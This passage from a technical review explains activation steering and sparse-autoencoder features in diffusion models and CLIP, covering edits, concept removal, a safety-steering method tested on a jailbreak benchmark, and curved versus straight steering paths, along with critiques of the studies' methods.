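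On the same 4,703 prompts, SHIFT reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in images from the four-step model FLUX.1-schnell from 612 to 105. The best fine-tuning method left 342. FID on ordinary prompts rose only from 31.6 to 31.9. Vectors computed on FLUX.1-schnell worked almost as well on the 28-step FLUX.1-dev as that model's own vectors, reducing detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for its own.

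Small features of a face were much harder to change, which matters for an edit like ageing. Two people checked pictures for glasses without knowing which ones were steered. Even at the highest strength, the share with glasses fell only from 93% to 52%, and the rest of the picture changed a great deal. LPIPS outside the target region, averaged over glasses, hats and smiles, rose from 0.27 at the lowest strength to 0.54 at the highest. The paper offers only example pictures for making an old face young.

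It does, however, compare different blocks and steps in the same model:

| What *SHIFT* steered in FLUX.1-schnell | Similarity to "Snoopy" | Change in pictures of Pikachu (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 | – |
| Pooled embedding only | 26.5 | 19.7 |
| Pooled embedding and first third of the blocks | 21.7 | 34.0 |
| Pooled embedding and middle third | 24.9 | 28.8 |
| Pooled embedding and last third | 26.2 | 23.8 |
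| Pooled embedding and all blocks, first two steps | 18.8 | 40.0 |
| Pooled embedding and all blocks, last two steps | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| Pooled embedding and all blocks, all four steps | 18.7 | 40.1 |

Steering the early blocks has the most effect, but steering any one third of the network works less well than steering all the blocks. Almost all of the effect comes from the first two denoising steps. Steering the blocks in the last two steps added nothing beyond the effect of steering the pooled embedding.

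### Early and late steps

The usual explanation for such results is that a diffusion model determines the layout of a picture in the early steps and the details in the late ones. Kwon and colleagues relied on this idea when they applied Δh only in the early steps, until the predicted picture was close enough to the final one (an LPIPS distance of 0.33). They used a longer interval for attributes that require larger changes, such as a Pixar style.

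The experiment with Snoopy doesn't test this explanation well, because SHIFT steers only text tokens. According to an analysis of FLUX.1-schnell that the paper cites, the text stream's share of the influence on the output falls from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the fourth. Late steering may therefore fail because the text tokens have little influence by then, even if the picture could still change. Steering the image tokens at late steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

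Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, provide more direct evidence. They trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about the final picture using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's image-token activations from partway through generation. A small network compresses the activations of 1,024 patches into 64 vectors, which are fed to the language model in place of words. The training data contained about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated pictures. Steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 generation steps each have a separate version of this system.

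At step 6, the reader correctly answered 67% of questions about details the prompt had left open, such as the colour of a letter. A vision-language model shown a preview of the picture decoded at the same step answered 44% correctly, and a reader given activations from the wrong picture answered 38% correctly. The activations therefore contain much of the picture before it is visible.

Answers about scene arrangement, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while answers about texture, clothing, hair and colour improved a lot. This broadly supports the usual explanation, with exceptions. The number of objects, arguably part of the layout, became readable mostly between steps 13 and 21, later than colour, which became readable mostly between steps 6 and 13. As Yamamoto and colleagues note, a wrong answer may also mean that the reader missed information that was there. A detail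 readable at step 6 could also still change later.

These results suggest that steering from the first step to make a face look older can change the whole face, but may also produce a different person in a different pose. Starting later should preserve the composition and still allow changes to skin and hair. Concept Sliders, a method that adjusts the model's weights, also starts late and runs the first steps with the original weights. *CASL* (2026) tests Concept Sliders as a baseline and applies it only after timestep 500 to preserve the picture.

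### Cancellation through guidance

Classifier-free guidance creates another problem for models that run once with the prompt and once without. If a steering vector shifts both predictions equally, guidance doesn't amplify the shift, but the two shifts are rarely equal, and the effect can then vanish or reverse. At a guidance scale of w = 5, a shift of a with the prompt and b without it combine to 5a − 4b, which is zero if b = 1.25a.

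Suppose the prompt is "a schoolgirl" and the steering vector represents old age. The prompt may limit how much the vector ages the face, but nothing limits it in the pass without the prompt. If the vector's effect is a = 1 with the prompt and b = 2 without it, guidance combines them as 5a − 4b = −3, and the face becomes younger. Adding the vector only to the pass with the prompt avoids this, but guidance then also amplifies any side effects of the vector.

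Some of the methods above don't have this problem. Kwon and colleagues' models take no prompt, FLUX.1-schnell runs without guidance, and FLUX.1-dev imitates guidance in a single pass.

### Vectors and weight adapters

Instead of adding a vector, one can train a small addition to the weights and scale it up or down. *Concept Sliders* (2023) does this with LoRA. In the version for text, the model with the adapter learns to predict

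v(c) + η(v(c⁺) − v(c⁻))

where v is the original model's prediction, c the prompt, and c⁺ and c⁻ the same prompt with opposite phrases added, such as "very old" and "very young". The number η determines how far the adapter goes. The adapter thus learns to do in one pass what a kind of guidance between the two phrases would do.

For concepts that are hard to put into words, the method uses pairs of pictures, such as a young face and an older version of it for ageing. The model learns to remove noise from the old face with the adapter's normal sign and from the young face with the sign reversed, so one adapter covers both directions.

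An adapter needs training, while CASteer only runs the model and averages activations. SHIFT takes about eight minutes to prepare a concept from 20 prompt pairs, and most of that time goes to fitting the classifiers. The result isn't necessarily compact. For nudity, the vectors take up 57 MB and the classifiers 182 MB.

The two approaches also overlap. Without clipping, and with one vector per layer for all steps, CASteer's formula can be built into the weights. If W is the last matrix of a cross-attention layer, the steered output comes from

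(I − βssᵀ)W = W − βs(sᵀW)

The second term is a LoRA of the simplest kind, with its two vectors computed from averages instead of training.

A strength of 1 means something different for each method, so Yamamoto and colleagues compared methods under a shared limit on how much the picture may change. They measured the change between the steered and unsteered pictures for the same prompt and noise using DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. For each method and attribute, they reported the highest success rate among the strengths whose average DreamSim score stayed within the limit.

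Their own method trains an adapter so that the natural-language reader gives a desired answer, for example that the picture is a pencil sketch. As a control, they trained another adapter the same way, but with a vision-language model that takes the decoded preview as input. The table shows average success over eight attributes, mostly styles, lighting and weather.

| Method | DreamSim up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
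|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained with the activation reader | 41% | 68% | 81% |
| Concept Sliders | 17% | 57% | 76% |
| Adapter trained with a vision-language model | 16% | 27% | 31% |

How much the reader's adapter outperforms Concept Sliders depends heavily on the budget. It succeeded more than twice as often with the tightest budget, but was only five percentage points ahead with the loosest. For watercolour, the adapter succeeded 84% of the time at a budget of 0.3, compared with 19% for Concept Sliders, but at 0.4 it fell behind, with 91% compared with 100%.

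Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for their own method but only four for Concept Sliders (1, 2, 4 and 8), so they may have missed a setting that fit the tightest budget. They also applied their own adapters only to the pass with the prompt, but applied Concept Sliders to both passes. They chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the final scores. Above all, every method in the comparison changes the weights, so the study doesn't show whether activation vectors are better or worse than adapters. Comparing the two under the study's budgets would be a good way to find out.

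### Different places for different attributes

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the reader to look for the parts of the network that determine an attribute. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or a blue door, and estimated how much each of 1,375 attention heads and other components contributed to the reader's output. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked components in one run with those from the other.

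Replacing four components switched the attribute in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 switched it in 86%. Replacing 32 random components switched it in 13%. One component in the first block ranked high for every attribute, but the others varied by attribute. For the colour of a door, for instance, the largest share came from block 14.

To check whether these components were specific to their attribute, the researchers trained adapters on only eight components at a time. Averaged over four attributes, steering succeeded 34% of the time with the components for the right attribute, 17% with those for a different attribute and 8% with random ones. The best place to intervene therefore depends on the attribute and sometimes also on the prompt, as in the spectacles experiment by Prakash and colleagues.

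## Features that recognise a concept and features that produce it

Difference in means, probes and most other methods start from a concept researchers have chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then search them for the one they want. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers usually look for a feature that responds to the concept, but steering with that feature doesn't always add the concept to a new output.

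### What a sparse autoencoder learns

For each of its features i, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector e_i and a decoder direction d_i. The standard version, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe, computes

z_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = Σ_i z_i d_i + c

where h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction, and b_i and c are learned constants. A feature fires when its coefficient z_i is above zero. Training minimises

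L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most coefficients to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few features. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The encoder vector e_i determines which activations make the feature fire. The decoder direction d_i is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, and steering adds a multiple of d_i to h. Neither term of L depends on what the later layers do with h, so training never tests whether adding d_i changes the output.

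Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 4 for beaches and 0 for everything else, but no later layer uses it. The second controls how blue the light is. Beaches have the activation (4, 2), an ordinary street has (0, 0) and a street at dusk has (0, 2). A feature with encoder direction e = (1, 0) and decoder direction d = (1, 0.5) fires only on beaches and reconstructs them perfectly, because 4 × (1, 0.5) = (4, 2). Anyone who looks at the pictures that make it fire will label it "beach". But adding d to the ordinary street makes the light bluer without adding sand or sea. The feature also doesn't fire on the street at dusk, even though its only effect on the image is to make the light bluer.

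### Which features change CLIP's output

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many features affect the output of CLIP's image encoder. They set one feature's coefficient to 150 at every patch, since higher values had no further effect, and recorded CLIP's probabilities for a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in these probabilities. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and a feature that divides it evenly among n words scores about 1/n.

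Of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 passed the threshold of 0.10, which corresponds to ten equally likely words. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, with all the probability on a single word. A feature for dragons, for example, strongly concentrated the probability on "dragon". Other features had almost no effect, or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the feature does not affect the output, that it works only together with others, or that the vocabulary lacks the right word.

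In a sample of a quarter of each, features could promote about 550 words, or 11% of the vocabulary, while the network's own neurons could promote about 50, or 1%. Features covered more words mainly because there are many more of them, as the share of steerable units was similar for both. The score also doesn't measure whether the word a feature promotes matches the pictures that activate it.

One could also strengthen whichever features are already firing. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, did this to improve CLIP's classification of photographs without any labels. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, multiplies all the active coefficients by the same factor and adds the resulting change to the activation. They show that, before a final rescaling, the result is

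h′ = h + α(h − c) + α(ĥ − h)

The last term is the autoencoder's error. If the reconstruction is perfect, this term is zero and the method only pushes the activation further from c, which is close to the average activation. That does not require an autoencoder. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points on three collections of photographs.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then estimated how much a better choice of features could improve accuracy. For each picture, they retrieved 50 similar ones, used their true labels to divide them into two groups, and compared the groups to decide which features to strengthen and which to weaken. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 64.0% to 85.4%. They conclude that useful features exist but are hard to select. However, most of the gain came from the labels, since a plain difference between CLIP's average activations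 for the same two groups reached 84.1% without using features. On another dataset with a different version of CLIP, the plain difference reached 80.4%, compared with 73.3% for the features.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error was a useful warning. With a dictionary trained on other kinds of pictures, steering lowered accuracy on photographs of aircraft from 24.9% to 18.6%. Turning steering off for every picture with a high reconstruction error restored accuracy to 24.9%, but only because this applied to nearly all the aircraft photographs.

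### Dictionaries for image generators

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained dictionaries of 5,120 features on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. To test the features, they generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. They located the animal in both pictures and ranked the features by how much each one's share of the total coefficients differed between the two. Then they generated one of the pictures again, subtracting some of its features and adding some from the other.

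In eight of nine kinds of edit, transferring features brought the picture closer to the new prompt (CLIP similarity) than transferring neurons or plain activation differences did, for the same amount of change from the original picture (LPIPS). The exception was deleting objects, where the object often just moved elsewhere. Each kind of edit had only 20 to 47 examples. Plain differences also worked well, and the more features one transfers, the closer this comes to transferring the whole difference. The advantage of features is that one can transfer only part of it. But every method in this test had access to the activations of a picture that already showed the desired result, so the test doesn't show whether one can find the right feature without such a picture.

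The features also worked in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and in the original Stable Diffusion XL without retraining. Because the original model uses guidance, Surkov and colleagues add a feature to the pass with the prompt and subtract it from the pass without the prompt, so that the effects in the two passes don't work against each other. Features at the bottleneck of the U-Net had little effect, although Kwon and colleagues had steered their prompt-free models there.

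*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary training on FLUX.1-schnell's activations left more than 99% of features dead, meaning that they almost never fired. A few dozen directions contain most of the variance in these activations, so a small number of features is enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction before training reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

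One of the resulting features fired on anime-style pictures. Adding its decoder direction had the expected effect with the prompt "A cartoon" but none with "A person", so the feature could strengthen the style in a related picture but not impose it on an unrelated one. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they fit what the earlier layers have produced. Subtracting features removed only small details. Steering at all seven steps left visible artefacts, so they steered only the first five. They show example pictures of steering but report no success rates.

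Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, train the autoencoder on the output of the text encoder T5 and do not modify the denoising network. They find features for an edit by comparing prompts such as "man on the beach" and "happy man on the beach", then change only the token for the person they want to edit. In their examples, this ages one person in a group without changing the others. The same directions work in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, because both use T5.

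### Finding a feature from a description

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether a short description is enough to find a feature that produces the desired change. They trained 150 dictionaries on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the activations or the starting values. Each dictionary uses 18,432 features to represent activations of 1,152 numbers.

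Good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether a dictionary is useful. One dictionary explained 99.97% of the variance in its activations while using 1.5% of its features, or about 280. Of 184 features that Xu and colleagues sampled from it, only one fired in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures. Starting training with the constant c set to the average activation brought more features into use in every comparison. For L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, this also improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK dictionaries already had plenty of usable features and did not consistently benefit. The dictionaries that steered best were mostly L1, although TopK reconstructed the same activations more accurately.

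To search a dictionary, Xu and colleagues take the 64 pictures in which each feature fires most strongly and cut out the patch where it fires. They average the patches' embeddings from SigLIP 2, which matches pictures with text as CLIP does. A direct search for "red dress" picks the feature whose average is most similar to the embedding of those words, but this may be a feature for dresses of any colour. A contrastive search therefore first subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress". To steer the model, they add the chosen feature's decoder direction to the dress's patches in a middle layer at every denoising step.

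The benchmark has 1,000 edits, covering 100 targets (such as a metal chair or an open umbrella) in ten scenes each. In half of the scenes the prompt leaves the attribute open, and in the other half it asks for something else, such as a green dress. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the description and the target region. For comparison, Xu and colleagues generated a picture from a prompt that included the change, and computed a dense vector from the difference between its activations and the original picture's in the target region. The search used only the description, without a picture of the change.

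| Gain in similarity (× 1,000) | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vector | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Best dictionary, contrastive search | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Average of 15 dictionaries, contrastive search | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Average of 15 dictionaries, direct search | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives, reuses the same dictionaries. With the best dictionary, a single feature recovered 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense vector's gain. Colours and patterns were easier to change than states and shapes, such as whether an umbrella is open.

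These percentages are probably too high. For each edit, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the one with the highest gain, which inflates the results. They did the same for the dense vector, but the ratio can still be too high. If choosing the best strength alone produced a gain of 10 in both cases, the share recovered on Nitro-1-PixArt would be (22.6 − 10) / (29.0 − 10) = 66% instead of 78%. The benchmark doesn't include randomly chosen features, which would show how large this effect is. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, the strength and the winner, so any bias in its scores affects all three choices. Choosing the best strength is less of a problem when comparing direct and contrastive search, because both were tried at the same ten strengths. Contrastive search won for every dictionary in all three models.

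Better control of the target did not consistently protect the rest of the picture. Contrastive search reduced changes outside the target region, compared with direct search, for 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint and none on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects a feature by the patches that activate it, whereas side effects depend on what its decoder direction adds. The method for choosing the strength may also contribute, because it did not account for changes outside the region. In one red-dress example, doubling the strength did not increase the gain but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

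Steering with features from the contrastive search changed the rest of the image less than rewriting the prompt did. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, was 0.05 to 0.25 outside the target region with these features, compared with 0.29 to 0.42 with a prompt that included the change. The rewritten prompt raised similarity by 0.036 to 0.039, somewhat more than the features did.

### Removing a concept

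To remove a concept, a method can use a feature's encoder to find where the concept is present, then subtract the feature's decoder direction there. *SAeUron* (2025) removes concepts from diffusion models this way. It achieved the best results at the time on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects, and withstood adversarial attacks. Generation took 10% longer. The method also removed some concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately.

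Xu and colleagues adapted this approach to remove ten artistic styles with one feature each. They multiplied the feature's coefficient by a negative number whenever it exceeded a threshold. Using the best dictionary that kept other styles and objects at least 90% recognisable, they stopped a classifier from recognising the target style in 53.8% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro-1-PixArt. When they used a feature for a different style, the figures were only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the effect depends on choosing the right feature. They picked the dictionaries using these same results, which inflates the figures somewhat. Success varied by style and model. On SANA-Sprint, the method removed mosaics well but hardly affected neon lines, and on Nitro-1-PixArt it was the other way round.

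Recognition can be much more accurate than this. Xu and colleagues used labelled pictures to help select a single SANA-Sprint feature, which separated nude pictures from others with a score of 0.98 on 118 new pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nudity may be easier to detect than a style, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### A labelled dictionary for safety

In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues used features to prevent vision-language models from giving harmful answers. They began with more than 15,000 nouns from the lexical database WordNet. For each noun, they retrieved 50 captioned photographs that matched it and 50 that didn't, and used the difference in means between the two sets as the concept's vector. Another model rated which concepts were desirable and which were harmful. Luo and colleagues then used the concept vectors as starting values for an autoencoder's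 decoder directions. After training, they labelled a feature as desirable or harmful if its decoder direction was close to the average vector of the top-rated concepts in that group. During generation, they subtract the harmful features' contribution and add a fixed amount of the desirable features.

| Safety score on JailBreakV-28K (0 to 1) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
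| No steering | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Safety prompt | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 20 concept vectors, no autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| DACO | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

JailBreakV-28K is a collection of attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers, and another model judged the responses. DACO also had smaller side effects than the plain concept vectors. Qwen's accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell from 54.6% to 52.1% with DACO and to 44.1% with the vectors. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 9% to 11% with DACO and to 18% with the vectors.

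The concept dictionary explains only a small part of the improvement. A TopK autoencoder without starting values from the dictionary still scored 0.82 on Qwen. The comparison with plain vectors may also favour DACO, because Luo and colleagues explored DACO's settings on the JailBreakV-28K and MMMU benchmarks themselves, but used one fixed strength from earlier work for all 20 vectors.

### The dispute over language models

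*AxBench* (2025) compared several ways of steering text models and found that prompting and other simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the autoencoders' weaker results to the choice of features. It gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that the feature's decoder direction promotes most directly. The input score measures how well these words match the text that makes the feature fire. The output score measures how well they match the text the model generates when steered with the feature. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

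In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) nearly matched LoRA fine-tuning on AxBench by selecting and labelling features with supervision. This partly answers the criticism, but it gives up one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders, that they need no labels. Anyone with labelled examples could also compute a difference in means.

Steering with more features doesn't solve the problem of choosing them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked text-model features with several existing methods and steered with the top k. Performance did not improve steadily as k grew, because features with little or even negative effect began to outweigh the useful ones. Replacing half of the top features with random ones from around or just below the cut-off sometimes improved the results. If the ranking were good, random replacements should only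 rarely do better, by luck.

D-Scope's search selects a feature by the patches that make it fire, which is the same kind of evidence the input score uses. One could instead take the ten best matches for a description, steer a few trial pictures with each, and keep the feature that works best. This would take little compute with one-step generators, but the chosen feature would then need to be tested on new pictures at a fixed strength.

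## Intermediate degrees of a concept and curved paths

A steering vector that turns a sunny sky into a stormy one at full strength won't necessarily produce a partly cloudy sky at half strength. A concept is linearly identifiable if pictures fall in the right order along some direction, here from sunny to stormy. Linear traversability is a much stronger claim, because it requires that moving along that direction also passes through the activations the model computes for real intermediate weather.

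Suppose activations have two numbers, one for how dark the sky is and one for white clouds. Sunny is (0, 0), partly cloudy is (1, 2) and stormy is (4, 0), because a storm has dark clouds but no white ones. The first number ranks all three correctly. But every point on the straight line from sunny to stormy, such as (2, 0) at half strength, has 0 as its second number, so white clouds never appear.

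Pictures can be ranked by many visual attributes along a single linear direction, at least in the embeddings of image encoders. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) looked for the direction that best sorts pictures by an attribute in each of seven encoders. The average rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for age on one dataset and 0.73 to 0.87 for crowd size. A nonlinear network given the same embeddings reached only 0.88 for age. Sometimes two pictures from opposite extremes were enough to find a useful direction. Head position was harder to rank, with correlations of 0.43 for turning left or right and 0.22 for tilting sideways. The study only sorted existing pictures, so it did not test the effect of moving embeddings along these directions.

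### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known failure of linear traversal comes from text models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months in circles. On a circle of radius 1, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, while Tuesday and Wednesday are on the circle itself.

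In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved an activation along the curve, the most likely answer went through the days in order, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the straight path took the output 2.8 times as far from the model's ordinary answers as the curved path did. *Curveball Steering* (2026), also on text models, gets a curved path by computing the direction in a space that includes products of the original coordinates.

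Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test on a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car climbs a hill. Steering along the straight path made the car blur and then jump to its destination, while steering along the curved path moved it smoothly.

However, a smooth curve doesn't prove that the positions between its points mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the same text model around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28, and the output stayed close to one day, then switched quickly to the next. They also looked for inputs whose activations lie between two days. Time of day was a natural candidate, but moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same length in another direction changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty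 between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not around the rim. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Weekdays have no real intermediate values, though, so this finding may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour or weather.

### Fitting a path through five stages

Image generators allow a more direct test, because a researcher can prompt for an intermediate stage and inspect the picture. Butt and colleagues defined five ordered stages for each of ten concepts. The stages for hair were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. Those for weather ran from bright sunshine through haze and overcast to a black storm. They generated each concept's five pictures from the same noise, changing only the phrase that named the stage. They recorded what block 18 of FLUX.1-schnell added to each patch's activation.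 They chose this block because switching off its contribution removed the attribute from the picture.

The ratio ρ measures how far an intermediate stage lies from the line between the extremes. It is the length of the part of the stage's displacement from the first stage that is at right angles to the line, divided by the length of the whole displacement. In the weather example, partly cloudy is displaced by (1, 2), so ρ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. In FLUX.1-schnell, ρ was above 0.4 for every intermediate stage and usually above 0.7.

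Butt and colleagues interpret 0.7 as meaning that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line. If ρ is a ratio of lengths, as the name "residual norm" implies, 30% is too low, because √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 71% of the length lies along the line. The stages are still far from the line. Some of that distance may come from the wording, since each stage has its own phrase, which can change other things in the picture.

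Their method, KANSteer, replaces the straight line with a learned path γ. One function, e, assigns each activation x a position z = e(x) on the path, and γ(z) gives the point at that position. Training makes γ(e(x_j)) − γ(e(x_i)) match the observed difference x_j − x_i for every pair of stages, with a penalty if the positions come out in the wrong order. Steering by α then gives

x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

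so the vector depends on where the activation already is. In the example, let γ(0) = (0, 0), γ(1) = (1, 2) and γ(2) = (4, 0). With α = 1, the method adds (1, 2) to a sunny sky, which brings in white clouds, and (3, −2) to a partly cloudy one, which removes them and darkens the sky. If the path is straight, γ(z) = c + zw, and the added vector is

[c + (z + α)w] − [c + zw] = αw

This is ordinary steering, which uses the same vector for every activation. KANSteer is named after Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which it uses to learn a separate function of z for each of the 3,072 coordinates.

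### How much the curve helps

The table compares the curve with a single straight direction fitted to the same stages, with scores averaged over the ten concepts. Higher directional CLIP similarity and lower FID are better. FID here compares the steered pictures with pictures generated by prompting for the stages.

| Test | Directional CLIP, line | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
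|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted on the first three stages only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve once, on activations from one-step generation, and reused it unchanged for four-step generation and for FLUX.1-dev. They used separate pictures to choose the best strength for each stage, for both the curve and the straight line, so badly spaced strengths don't explain the line's lower scores.

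The last row tests extrapolation. A curve fitted only on straight to wavy hair could still produce curly and coily hair, while the linear direction produced artefacts. But the curve's FID was more than twice as high as when it was fitted on all five stages, so it only partly recovered the missing stages.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from following the intermediate stages. In seven of the ten concepts, the curve's advantage in directional CLIP on the one-step model was largest at the final stage, where a line between the extremes should do well. For a black storm, similarity to the prompted picture was 0.93 with the curve and 0.72 with the line. For haze, the first step away from sunshine, it was 0.91 with the curve and 0.90 with the line. One possible reason is that the straight direction was a compromise between all the stages and didn't point exactly at the last one. Another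 is that KANSteer computes a different vector for each patch, whereas the straight-line method adds the same vector to every patch. A control that used a separate difference in means for each stage, applied equally to all patches, would show how much of the gain comes from the curved route.

The learned paths are also only moderately curved. Even for hair curliness, where the effect was strongest, a straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the path. And the curved paths don't always do better. On the one-step model, the straight direction had higher directional CLIP scores for summer and autumn and changed the picture less in every season after spring.

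### Smooth results from fixed directions

Other work has made gradual changes by scaling a single vector. Kwon and colleagues did this at the bottleneck of a U-Net. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) also added a smile there with a difference vector.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman add one vector to the output of the text encoder. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts, and the vector is the difference between the two sides of these pairs in the mean embedding of the words that express the concept. The language model also chooses which words of a new prompt to steer. Steering only the first token had little effect, and steering all tokens changed too much of the picture.

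A search then sets the strengths by generating a few pictures, comparing neighbouring ones using DreamSim, and moving or adding strengths until the visual differences are roughly equal. This can turn a sudden jump into several smaller steps, but all the strengths still lie on the same straight line, so the search can't reach partly cloudy if it isn't on that line.

On FLUX.1-dev, the method scored 0.38 for how well the edit succeeded, about the same as Concept Sliders, which needs training (0.36). Ekin and Gandelsman measure continuity with

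MID = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

where p_i is the share of the total change in meaning that happens at step i of the slider, and q_i is the share of the visual change. Lower is better, and the two methods scored 0.39 and 0.41. But a slider that makes its entire change in a single step has p = q = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and gets a perfect score of 0. A good MID therefore doesn't show that the slider is smooth, let alone that it passes through real intermediate states.

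*SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothness more directly, on 285 edits at eight evenly spaced settings. Two strong vision-language models judged which of two pictures at neighbouring settings showed the edit more strongly. Of the seven methods, one listed as TextSteer, probably Ekin and Gandelsman's, scored lowest, with the pictures in the expected order in 50.5% of comparisons, and a trained adapter scored highest, with 78.5%. Ties counted as failures, and even spacing may have removed the benefit of the search for strengths.

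According to the same study, sliders jump even when the path is right because the later layers respond nonlinearly, so equal changes inside the network can produce very unequal changes in the picture. Zarei and colleagues reduce the jumps by training each middle setting to have image features halfway between those of its neighbours. This makes the changes along the slider more even, but it can work against KANSteer's goal. In the weather example, the halfway point between sunny and stormy is the darker sky without white clouds.

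### Whether the findings conflict

The results may simply concern different places in the model. A straight path through the text embeddings can become curved by block 18, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Even within one model, straight lines work better in some places than in others. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) repeats Kwon's finding for the bottleneck but explains that straight lines work badly between two samples of starting noise, because noise vectors nearly all have the same length and the average of two independent ones is only about 71% as long.

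The studies also test different concepts. Rust or wetness can increase without passing through a distinct stage, but a caterpillar becomes a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. Even studies of the same concept often cover different ranges of it. Kwon's vector goes from a neutral face to a smile, whereas Butt and colleagues' stages run from sobbing to laughing. Their straight direction performed worst at the neutral face in the middle, and they found that the learned paths look straighter over shorter intervals. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, likewise treat directions as local and compute new ones around each prompt.

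Finally, some studies measure whether a series of pictures changes evenly and others whether it contains the named stages, and a series can do one without the other. It is therefore too broad to claim either that generators don't represent concepts linearly or that a fixed vector is enough. For the ten concepts in FLUX.1, the evidence favours the curve, though it rests on automatic scores, mostly from CLIP and similar models. Zarei and colleagues found such scores too noisy for judging small steps between neighbouring pictures.

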